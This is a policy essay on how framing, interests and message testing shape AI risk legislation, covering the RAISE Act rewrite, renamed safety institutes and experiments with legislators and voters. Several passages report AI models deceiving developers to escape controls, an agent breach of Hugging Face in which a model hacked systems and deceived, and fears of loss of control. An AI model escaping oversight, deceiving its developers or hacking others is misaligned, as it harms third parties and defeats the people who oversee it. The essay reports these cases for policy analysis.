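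Idaho is the clearest example of a bill's framing and text changing together, but it doesn't show which changed first. The sponsor may have decided to drop the bias requirement to win votes and then found an argument to match. The two Colorado bills differed in their frames, tools, witnesses and affected industries, so the result can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, and the frames used to defeat other bills may have been different.

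Their most useful finding for AI risk policy is that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a disclosure rule as a first step, while Republicans accept it as a way to prevent stricter ones. Supporters and opponents of AI risk policy have since had the same disagreement over S.B. 53. Alex Bores said that some in industry were treating the bill as the ceiling for safety rules, but that it was "merely a first step", according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

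### Threat and opportunity in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg test the link between problem and remedy on a much larger scale, using 5,317 parliamentary speeches about AI and work. They had a language model record whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers and, separately, what the speaker wanted to do about it. Speakers who described a threat mostly wanted regulation or restrictions, while those who described an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment and faster adoption. Training was about equally popular in all party families, perhaps because it fits both views of AI.

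Many of the proposals for regulation had little to do with the workplace. The largest group, 36%, concerned copyright and protection for the media and creative industries. Only 13% concerned platform work, human oversight or software that manages workers. Writers, musicians and publishers already had organisations and laws to defend when generative AI arrived, which may explain why their demands came first.

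The language model's labels matched a human coder's well, but the speeches don't show whether frames lead to remedies or remedies lead to frames. Politicians usually present a problem with a remedy that fits it, and a speaker who already favours investment has good reason to describe AI as an opportunity. The speeches also show only what politicians proposed, and coalition bargaining, courts and lobbying decide much of what becomes law.

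### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York's RAISE Act is a better test because we can compare the texts, and neither the legislature nor the governor changed between them. Bores first proposed requiring developers to have a safety plan, let an outsider review it, protect employees who report risks and disclose serious incidents. Legislators removed the outside audits and the employee protections before the final vote (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, 2026). Bores's office thought existing labour law already covered most of the conduct in the employee section.

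The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, still went further than S.B. 53. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. They had to publish a safety plan, put safeguards in place and record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. They also could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons or from crimes that an AI committed without meaningful human intervention.

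Opponents of New York Senate Bill S6953B used several frames at once. In its *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025), the trade group NetChoice said the bill would add to a patchwork of state rules, blame developers for what malicious users did, punish vaguely defined misuse, stifle innovation and compel speech in violation of the First Amendment. A joint letter from trade groups and think tanks, published by R Street Institute (2025), contrasted the bill's "speculative benefits" with its costs and complained that New York would become a de facto national regulator.

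The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open models and whose members include Meta, IBM and several universities, argued in a June letter to the legislature's leaders that the RAISE Act would in effect ban large open models in New York (AI Alliance, 2025). This was exaggerated but, like the similar complaint about S.B. 1047, had some basis, because the bill made foreseeable misuse part of the test for harm. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that the group's November advertisements focused on jobs instead, under the title "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". That title described the bill poorly, because the bill put no duties on most employers.

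Supporters also framed the bill as protecting children, which didn't match its text. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. In December, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) helped organise a letter to Governor Kathy Hochul from more than 150 parents. Preventing a catastrophe would presumably benefit everyone, including children, but nothing in the bill was specifically about children.

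Hochul answered with a draft that copied S.B. 53 almost word for word. New York's governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature then passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, and she reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused. After negotiations, she signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. The legislature then passed the rewrite, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table compares the two texts.

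| | As the legislature passed it | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Smaller models trained to imitate frontier models | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | Not covered |
| Harm that counts | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |
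| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; developers publish a summary of their risk assessment |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Published summaries |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | Attorney general, plus a new office that can write rules and that large developers pay for |
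| Risks from models used inside the company | No separate report | Summary to the state, normally every three months |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The 72-hour deadline, which supporters celebrated, achieves less than it seems to because the rewrite also narrowed what counts as an incident. Under the June text, a developer had to report the theft of a model, a serious failure of its controls or a model acting on its own, if there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the rewrite, theft and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape its controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted under the June text but might not under the rewrite, because nobody was hurt.

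Losing the ban on dangerous releases and the attorney general's explicit power to ask a court for an order under the act mattered much more than the smaller fines. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes and $10 million in less than an hour and a half. The revenue threshold also leaves out developers that spend heavily but earn little, including some Chinese companies.

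Hochul wrote in her approval message that the original bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). In her announcement, reprinted by EIN Presswire as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, she said that New York and California now had a "unified benchmark". Copying California's text was the remedy for both the complaint about vagueness and the complaint about a patchwork of laws. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

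Most of the legislators' losses brought New York into line with California, though most of the provisions they won back differed from California's. California's text came out of an earlier fight in which the industry helped defeat S.B. 1047. By framing the issue as a patchwork of state laws, opponents could therefore extend that victory to New York without arguing again about whether a ban on dangerous releases was a good idea.

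This doesn't show that the frame caused the rewrite. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, one industry group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York that year, and Hochul may have given in to pressure and chosen a respectable reason for doing so. But pressure alone would explain the veto NetChoice had asked for equally well. The frame helps explain why she chose California's law as the compromise.

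New York has done more to implement the rewritten law than its critics expected. In November 2026 it opened a registration portal for large developers and launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI and help review companies' safety plans, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general also announced a unit for AI enforcement. The new office can add reporting duties by regulation, so New York's rules may diverge from California's again.

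### Official changes of words in 2025

In 2025, governments also changed how they described AI. We can check whether more than the wording changed by comparing what the institutions and texts covered before and after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute: dangerous capabilities, loss of control, effects on society | AI Security Institute: weapons, cyberattacks, crime and loss of control, but not bias or free speech |
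| American institute | AI Safety Institute: voluntary tests of frontier models, safety guidance | Center for AI Standards and Innovation: voluntary tests, foreign models, opposition to burdensome rules abroad |
| International summits | Bletchley Park, 2023: warning of catastrophic harm | Paris, 2025: access to AI, jobs, energy use |
| EU AI Act | Rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |

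The British institute came out of an earlier reframing. In March 2023 the government had planned to rely on existing regulators and to promote innovation. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that the government changed its approach to AI in response to a sense of crisis and talk of an existential threat. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it also removed bias from the institute's work and added a team on criminal misuse. Research on loss of control continued, and in December 2026 the institute published its findings on how models are becoming harder to monitor. The renaming therefore changed little for work on catastrophic risk, while people worried about discrimination lost more.

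The American institute also kept testing models after its name changed that June. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary agreements with it in 2024, and five large developers now let it evaluate models before release. But its mandate changed. Its officials had been responsible for developing safety practices, and now they also had to resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. That could discourage them from endorsing a standard that other governments might make compulsory.

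Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in 2023, but the Paris meeting was called the AI Action Summit, and its focus had clearly moved away from safety. Vice President JD Vance told the audience, as Jacobson and colleagues note, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." About 60 countries signed a closing statement that mentioned safety but put much more emphasis on access and sustainability. The United States and Britain did not sign it. No government repealed a law because of the summit, since neither the Paris statement nor the earlier declarations were binding. But companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the time of the Paris meeting, and several did. California and New York later made such frameworks compulsory, so one of the most practical results of the safety summits lasted even after the summits' focus changed.

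The European Union's change affected legal duties much more directly. The AI Act was built largely around ethics and rights. In November 2025 the European Commission, citing competitiveness and simplification, proposed to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, and to reduce paperwork for mid-sized companies. It had already withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability that February. The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models had started to apply in August 2025 and were not postponed. The proposal would therefore make job applicants and borrowers wait longer for protection, but leave the duties on catastrophic risk in place.

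In Britain and the EU, the new security frame weakened protections against present harms more than it weakened AI risk policy. "Security" still covers weapons and loss of control, but it hardly covers a biased hiring program. Critics of extinction talk could fairly cite this as a drawback of the frame, although the governments that adopted it were trying to move away from the language of AI safety campaigners.

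### Interests and elections as the rival explanation

A simpler explanation is that interests and elections decide policy, and politicians then pick frames to justify it. A lot of evidence supports this. Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration then changed its language. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties talk more about AI's opportunities than opposition parties do, even after controlling for party family, country and year. In Idaho, the head of a trade group for bail insurers helped write the bill on jail software. The software threatened his members' business, so transparency was a convenient frame for him.

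But interests and elections don't explain everything. Colorado legislators split along party lines on insurance but not on facial recognition, with no election between the two votes. Radical-right parties get many votes from workers whose jobs are exposed to automation, but Chueri and Törnberg found that these parties talk about AI almost exactly as mainstream conservatives do. If their voters' interests determined the frame, they would sound more like the radical left. Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Seven months later, it had passed no such law and had renamed the AI Safety Institute. Judging by the election result alone, one would have expected the opposite, though the government's wish for investment and good relations with Washington may explain what happened.

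Events also shape policy. In June 2026, Trump signed the order for voluntary reviews of frontier models, a year after his administration had taken "safety" out of the institute's name. The president was the same and the industry's interests had not changed much, but officials had become alarmed by Mythos's hacking abilities. Framing the issue as security let them respond without returning to the language of Biden's policy.

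How strict a law can be probably depends largely on interests and elections, while frames have more influence over which provisions it contains and whom it protects. Researchers could test this by following bills whose sponsors change their argument but not the bill's text, and checking whether the votes, witnesses and amendments change. Idaho's sponsor changed both at once, so his case can't settle the question.

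A popular frame can also produce a different law from the one supporters of AI risk policy want. Parents worried about AI helped the campaign for the RAISE Act. In October 2026 Hochul signed the law on chatbots and minors, which restricts manipulative responses and the encouragement of suicide or disordered eating. That law addresses those parents' concerns far more directly than a frontier developer's safety plan does. A legislator who had voted for the RAISE Act to protect children could reasonably conclude that this goal had now been met.

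## Which replies persuade policymakers

A sound reply to an objection doesn't always persuade legislators, and researchers know little about which replies do. Very few researchers have run experiments on legislators. Most tests of messages about AI recruited ordinary voters, whose opinions reach legislators only indirectly. Supporters of stricter rules ran several of these tests.

### Experiments with legislators

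In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff ran the most direct test so far. With a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type was framed around either competition or ethics, and legislators were randomly assigned one of the six resulting versions.

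Schiff and Schiff then counted which offices clicked a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The gap was too small for them to conclude that stories work better. Both increases are relative to the control email's response rate. If 10 of every 100 offices had responded to that email, for example, a 34% increase would mean that 13 or 14 of every 100 responded to the stories.

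Clicks on a fact sheet are also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. Legislators may open one to find out what the other side is planning, and in many offices an assistant reads the email. Schiff and Schiff didn't measure anyone's opinion of a bill, and no opponent sent the same offices a rival story, as would happen in a real policy debate. The stories concerned a wrongful arrest and rivalry with China, so the result may not apply to catastrophic risk. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT existed and before AI companies began spending heavily on elections.

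Still, the study suggests that advocates lose nothing by telling a story about a technical subject. Legislators were more likely to engage if their state had no AI laws or if they served in a professional legislature, which has more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the least information were also the hardest to reach.

Another experiment, which wasn't about AI, came closer to measuring votes. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, reports on briefings he gave while working for a caucus in a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random. He could then compare legislators' positions on bills they had been briefed on (about 300 pairings of legislator and bill) with their positions on the others (about 900). The Niskanen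 Center's interview with him, *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, presents the result as an optimistic finding about lawmakers. A caucus of fellow legislators probably gets a warmer hearing than an outside campaign does, so advocates for AI rules shouldn't expect the same success, but they could copy the method.

Who delivers a reply may matter as much as its content. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey of 129 state legislators, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a source of advice on AI. The parties agreed more about academics, whom both ranked second on ethical and social questions and third on security and competitiveness. About 45% of the legislators said they would support making companies assess the risks of certain AI products, with no reliable difference between the parties. The group was small and chose to respond, but its answers fit Colorado's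 bipartisan vote on a facial recognition measure that academics had supported.

In February 2026, the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* reported that 57% of the congressional aides who responded to one survey wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI rules. The share was almost identical among Republicans and Democrats, according to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*. That is encouraging for supporters of a federal floor, but few people would say they oppose a combination described as "reasonable". The survey also recorded what aides already thought, so it can't show which arguments would change their minds.

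### Campaigners' own reports

Advocates who brief lawmakers have far more experience persuading them than the experimenters do, but much less reason to report failure. Their accounts also have no comparison group. The best-documented accounts come from ControlAI, a British nonprofit. It says that in little more than a year it briefed over 200 parliamentarians about extinction risk "without mincing words", and that more than 110 British lawmakers joined its call to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security. It also credits its work with prompting two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

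*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment published on a forum for effective altruists, reports that eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored an amendment that would create legal powers to deal with catastrophic AI risk. They included John McDonnell, from the left of Labour, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, both of whom had signed ControlAI's statement. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when the assessment appeared.

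These results are evidence against the idea that lawmakers laugh at anyone who mentions extinction, but weaker evidence that plain talk of extinction works better than something milder. Lawmakers who accept a meeting with ControlAI may already be worried, and signing a statement is easy. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she didn't learn twice as much by doubling the number of her meetings. That would be expected if every meeting followed a similar approach. ControlAI could learn more by randomly choosing half of the lawmakers who agree to meet to hear about extinction first, while the other half hear about cyberattacks first, and then comparing how many in each half sign.

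### Message tests with voters

CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize* (2025) describes New York University research that found state legislators take cues from national politicians and from their own constituents, above all politically engaged partisans. A message that appeals to the average voter may therefore do little to persuade a Republican legislator if it doesn't appeal to committed Republicans. This matters more now that the parties have moved apart. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* collected members' public statements and found that most Democrats want more guardrails and most Republicans prefer a hands-off approach.

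The most relevant test of conservative opinion is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script to show which passages they like. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In July, the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the breach, many were horrified, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

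That makes sense if conservatives distrust the executives' motives, since the breach didn't depend on anyone's forecast. But other changes Engagious made between the rounds may also have helped. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Engagious doesn't name its sponsor or say how many people took part.

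The participants supported specific measures whether or not they feared catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, incident reports, an emergency shutdown and tighter export controls on chips. Conservatives accepted regulation "grudgingly" and preferred these measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried instead that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. An advocate of a modest bill may therefore not need to win the argument about extinction.

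Engagious also tested an opposing script promising great gains in health, food production and the economy, and it did badly. But people who favour guardrails seem to have chosen its arguments, and opponents of AI risk policy have better ones, such as the cost to small firms. A fair test would use a script written by Leading the Future. One opposing argument, about China, did worry participants. Some conservative men asked what would hold China back if the United States restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

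Larger tests suggest that extinction is the weakest theme for a mass audience. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last.

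This method ranks messages against each other, so something comes last even if every message works. It also measures how people judge messages, not what they do. That difference showed in the researchers' own focus groups, where participants cared about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, so three messages may be too few to represent a theme. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They attribute the weakness of extinction messages to people's reluctance to think about death and their poor grasp of exponential growth, but the test wasn't designed to check either explanation.

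Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tried to measure action more directly. In a randomised trial of March 2026, it had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. It put the results on a scale that gave the strongest theme 100:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
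| Human extinction | 14 |

The scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but people who get angry easily may also sign petitions easily, so this doesn't show that campaigners should try to make people angry. Job losses ranked first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one, which is a good reason not to build a national campaign on either.

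Social Change Lab has also taken a side. Its essay for Waging Nonviolence (2025) set out what an AI safety movement would need in order to grow, starting with grievances. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a request for $52,750 to fund research of this kind, lists the group's donors over the previous year, including the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund. The climate funding could raise doubts about the group's finding that environmental harm was the most mobilising, but the group had announced its methods in advance, which limits how far anyone could steer the result.

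A British project aimed at politicians reached a more hopeful conclusion. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* draws on five focus groups and a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults, with the Minderoo Foundation as a partner in the survey. It claims that some language about AI appeals to supporters of both Reform, on the right, and the Greens, on the left, and that politicians in Westminster aren't using it.

### When people hear the other side

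Legislators hear competing arguments, but most message tests leave this out. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the AI risk research group AI Impacts, shows how much it can matter. Across four polls, roughly 570 Americans estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, read an argument for the danger, and estimated again. The first poll listed counterarguments under each argument, and of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it. The main poll of 500 people left out the counterarguments. In that poll, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3%.

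AI Impacts calls its polls small and scrappy, and two of the results are reasons for caution about message tests. The polls included a dummy argument, irrelevant to extinction, that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, did worst at raising estimates of extinction risk. A reader suggested that it may have reassured participants, because it cited experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while participants had started with an average estimate of 24%.

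Other surveys suggest that support for regulation withstands opposing arguments better than belief in extinction risk does. The Fulcrum describes a February 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters, who read arguments for and against several AI proposals. Majorities found many of the opposing arguments convincing, including that regulation stifles innovation, but larger majorities of both parties found the arguments in favour convincing. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) later used the same format, with background information and arguments on both sides. These surveys were partly about rules on deepfakes and biased decisions, which are easier to defend than rules against loss of control.

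It also helps to know why people reject the claim that AI could cause extinction. In 2023, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked a sample of Americans about the one-sentence statement that ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. About 31% disagreed and explained why in their own words. Of those, 36% said that other problems mattered more, 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it wasn't a threat yet. Only 3% called it science fiction, although politicians and investors often do.

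Many of the people who disagreed objected to the comparison with nuclear war and might still have backed rules on AI. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, therefore warns that such comparisons may provoke a backlash. It was also struck by how many people saw no need to worry because AI wasn't dangerous yet. The best reply is that laws take years to write and enforce, which is easy to explain and doesn't require predicting when AI will become dangerous. The responses predate the incidents of 2026, so the "not yet" objection has probably weakened since.

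### Agreement and action

A message that changes people's opinions may not get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people on a range of political subjects. The chatbots raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence of a correlation between a chatbot's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour. A campaign that wants petitions signed may therefore be choosing almost at random if it picks the message with the best opinion scores.

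Political messages can even reduce action. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed competing political narratives about AI and jobs to 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The narratives moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction, but made them less likely to sign petitions on Change.org. This is the best evidence against simply leading with jobs. It suggests that people may agree with a message about jobs without acting on it, which is consistent with the findings of Trippenbach and colleagues, who asked which messages people found compelling.

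People are also poor judges of which messages will move them to act. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes an experiment that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users with advertisements for local talks by Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group. Urgent commands drew a better response than polite invitations, although earlier focus groups had suggested the opposite. Dial tests and rankings can cheaply weed out bad messages, but a campaign needs to test the remaining ones by measuring their effect on real behaviour, such as calls to a legislator's office.

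### Warning people in advance

People often keep relying on false claims after a correction. Inoculation warns them before they meet a misleading argument and explains what is wrong with it, on the theory that a weakened form of the argument builds resistance as a vaccine does. Supporters of S.B. 1047, for example, could have warned legislators early about the false claim that the bill jailed developers for honest mistakes.

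Warning people about misinformation in advance has worked moderately well on other subjects. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) tested warnings about election rumours on 4,293 American voters. Warnings written by a language model reduced belief in the rumours for at least a week. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) found that Instagram users who had seen a warning about manipulation techniques were 21 percentage points better at spotting manipulation in a headline, and the effect lasted five months. The quiz that measured this had only 806 participants.

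Other results are weaker. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* (Chun, Durbin and colleagues, 2024), a warning about dubious experts steered people away from unreliable sources but did not neutralise the misinformation. This limits the warning's value for legislators, who can't avoid a witness at a hearing. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five more studies and concludes that the protection is modest and fades fairly quickly without reminders.

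None of these experiments dealt with AI policy or involved legislators, so although inoculation is a reasonable way to follow Baum's advice about stopping misinformation early, it may not work on a committee. It is also easy to abuse. Warning legislators about the false jail claim is fair, but teaching them to treat every question about China as a manipulation technique would mislead them, because asking about China is reasonable.

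### The replies compared

The table lists the main reply to each objection and the evidence that the reply persuades people. It rates only that evidence, since a reply can be correct even if no one has tested whether it persuades.

| Objection | Reply | Evidence that it persuades | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks are speculative | Describe a real incident, and propose rules that produce evidence | Conservatives' reaction to the Hugging Face breach in Engagious' groups | Fair for incidents; untested for rules that produce evidence |
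| Rules slow innovation and create a patchwork | Exempt small firms, name specific duties and set a federal floor | Voters' response to both sides in The Fulcrum; aides' support for a federal–state mix in HillFaith | Fair for regulation in general; untested for the exemptions |
| China will win | Publishing a safety plan costs almost no time; larger limits should bind both countries | Support for a binding agreement among worried conservative men in Engagious' groups | Weak |
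| The policy serves its funders | Disclose the money, and back rules that cost the funders most | None | Untested |
| Extinction talk hides present harms | Many of the same tools serve both, and laws on present harms should stay | Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which extinction headlines did not reliably lower concern about present harms | Good on public concern; untested on legislators |

Events in Congress give the first reply some support. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported in September that lawmakers of both parties were floating proposals amid growing concern that developers could lose control of their models. The midterm elections were about two months away, so the breach can't be the only reason for the proposals. But Congress had heard executives' warnings for three years without doing much, and it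 moved faster after a documented breach.

The reply about China has at least one supporter in Congress. At a House hearing on competition with China, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said of AI from either country that "it should not be released until we know it's safe", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. He may have thought so long before anyone briefed him, though. Nobody seems to have tested the more precise reply that a safety plan causes almost no delay, while a slowdown might cause months of it. That reply would be simple to explain to a legislator, and it concedes the valid part of the objection.

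Pointing to a bill's size exemptions is the most promising untested reply. It answers the complaint about start-ups with a fact anyone can check in the bill, and a researcher could test it by adding one sentence to half of the emails in an experiment like Schiff and Schiff's. The effect of disclosing funding is harder to predict. A legislator who learns that one foundation funded three of the groups at a hearing will probably trust them less that day. Advocates should disclose the funding anyway, because it would do more damage if an opponent revealed it.

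### Concrete harms first, or catastrophe stated plainly

Supporters of AI risk policy disagree about whether to campaign on harms that people already feel or to speak openly about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues favour campaigning on harms to jobs and children, arguing that worry about everyday harms will make AI a higher public priority and so create demand for structural rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. Human detail seems to help with the larger dangers too. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, which reports a 2023 study, suggests putting a human face on the risk, but cautions that vividness can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done with nuclear power.

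However, demand for action on everyday harms may produce laws that address only those harms, such as New York's chatbot law. ControlAI avoids this problem by telling lawmakers plainly about catastrophe, so those who sign its statement know what they are supporting. This approach hasn't yet drawn large crowds. PauseAI UK describes a February 2026 march of about 300 people in London as the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI, and Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms, co-organised it.

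The two approaches may suit different audiences. An MP in a half-hour meeting can ask what loss of control means and get an answer, while most voters will see one sentence on a phone. Engagious tried combining them, putting present problems first, the Hugging Face breach second and catastrophe third. This seems to have worked, but Engagious didn't test it against a script that started with catastrophe, so the order may not matter.

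In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argues that building a mass movement at all would be a mistake. Useful demands change as the technology does, he says. A movement that had rallied around a fixed computing threshold or a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be campaigning for something unworkable, and its members would treat any change to its demands as betrayal. He also expects more popular causes, such as hostility to technology companies in general, to take the movement over, and he fears that its mistakes would damage expert groups that share its funders.

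Leicht's most serious warning is that safety groups could make genuine public support look manufactured by organising it. He thinks 99 senators voted against the ban on state AI laws because they believed the opposition was real, and the ban's supporters had no good answer. If safety groups had been organising the populist right beforehand, he thinks, the ban's supporters could have blamed the anger on a handful of donors. He would rather see narrow groups that speak for an actual constituency, as Encode does for young people.

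Part of this came true within a year, when Humans First was accused of astroturfing. But the accusation seems to have hurt mostly the group itself. Voters still grew warier of AI, and members of Congress proposed their strictest frontier rules so far between 19 November and 3 December 2026, after the midterm elections. Leicht's argument is also incomplete, because he concedes that quiet expert advocacy had won little by 2025. Legislators listen most to engaged partisans, and experts can't supply those. The safest course is probably to support groups that already have members and a cause of their own, publish who pays for what, and let the groups disagree with their funders in public.

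Whichever approach they choose, advocates have a duty not to mislead, and they will be tempted to because bad arguments can persuade. People rated an argument about music as a good reason to fear extinction, so a message's score doesn't show whether it is true. Advocates shouldn't present a frontier bill as protection for children, or describe a guess about the chance of extinction as a measurement. They should take particular care with the Hugging Face breach. Engagious' summary mentions that a model escaped, hacked others and engaged in deception. Legislators should also hear that OpenAI had told its agents to attack and had lowered their safeguards, and that the damage was small. Those facts might make the story less frightening, which Engagious could check by testing the fuller version with new groups. If conservatives still found it convincing, advocates would have a message they could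 defend at a hearing attended by OpenAI's lawyers.
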